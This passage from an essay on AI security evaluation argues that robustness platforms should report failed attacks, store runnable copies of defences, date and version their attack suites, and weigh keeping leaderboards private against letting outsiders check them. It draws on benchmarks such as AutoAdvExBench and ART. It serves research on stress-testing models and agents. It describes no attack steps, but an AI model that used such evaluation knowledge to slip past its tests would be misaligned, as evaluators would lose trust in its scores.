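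A platform should also report failed attacks. *APEX* discloses that an automated adaptive attack on one model did little better than the original attacks and was left out of the reported stress tests. Many papers disclose less, but the numbers would have helped readers judge whether the attack was weak or the model was hard to break.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that public materials allow inspection but don't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the results. The team choosing defences for *AutoAdvExBench* found 211 suitable papers with public code but, after a few hours' work on each, could run the defences from only 46. A platform that stores a working copy of each model and its software would let people attack old defences with new methods.

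Every score needs a date and a version number for the attack suite. The best attacker's result on real code in *AutoAdvExBench* rose from 21% in the March 2025 preprint to 37% in the version published that July. If a platform adds such an attacker to its suite, it also has to retest the old defences against it. Otherwise, newer defences will look worse just because they faced a stronger test. RobustBench has a column for outside evaluations that lets scores fall over time, but most RobustBench models haven't faced the same additional attacks.

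A platform that versions its suite must also decide how much of it to make public. Zou and colleagues plan to keep the ART leaderboard private and update it through new competitions, so that developers can't train their models on the test attacks. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the attacks or the judge, and *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that security benchmarks deserve the same suspicion as the systems they test. As a compromise, a platform could keep the current version private and publish it in full, with all its results, when the next one replaces it.
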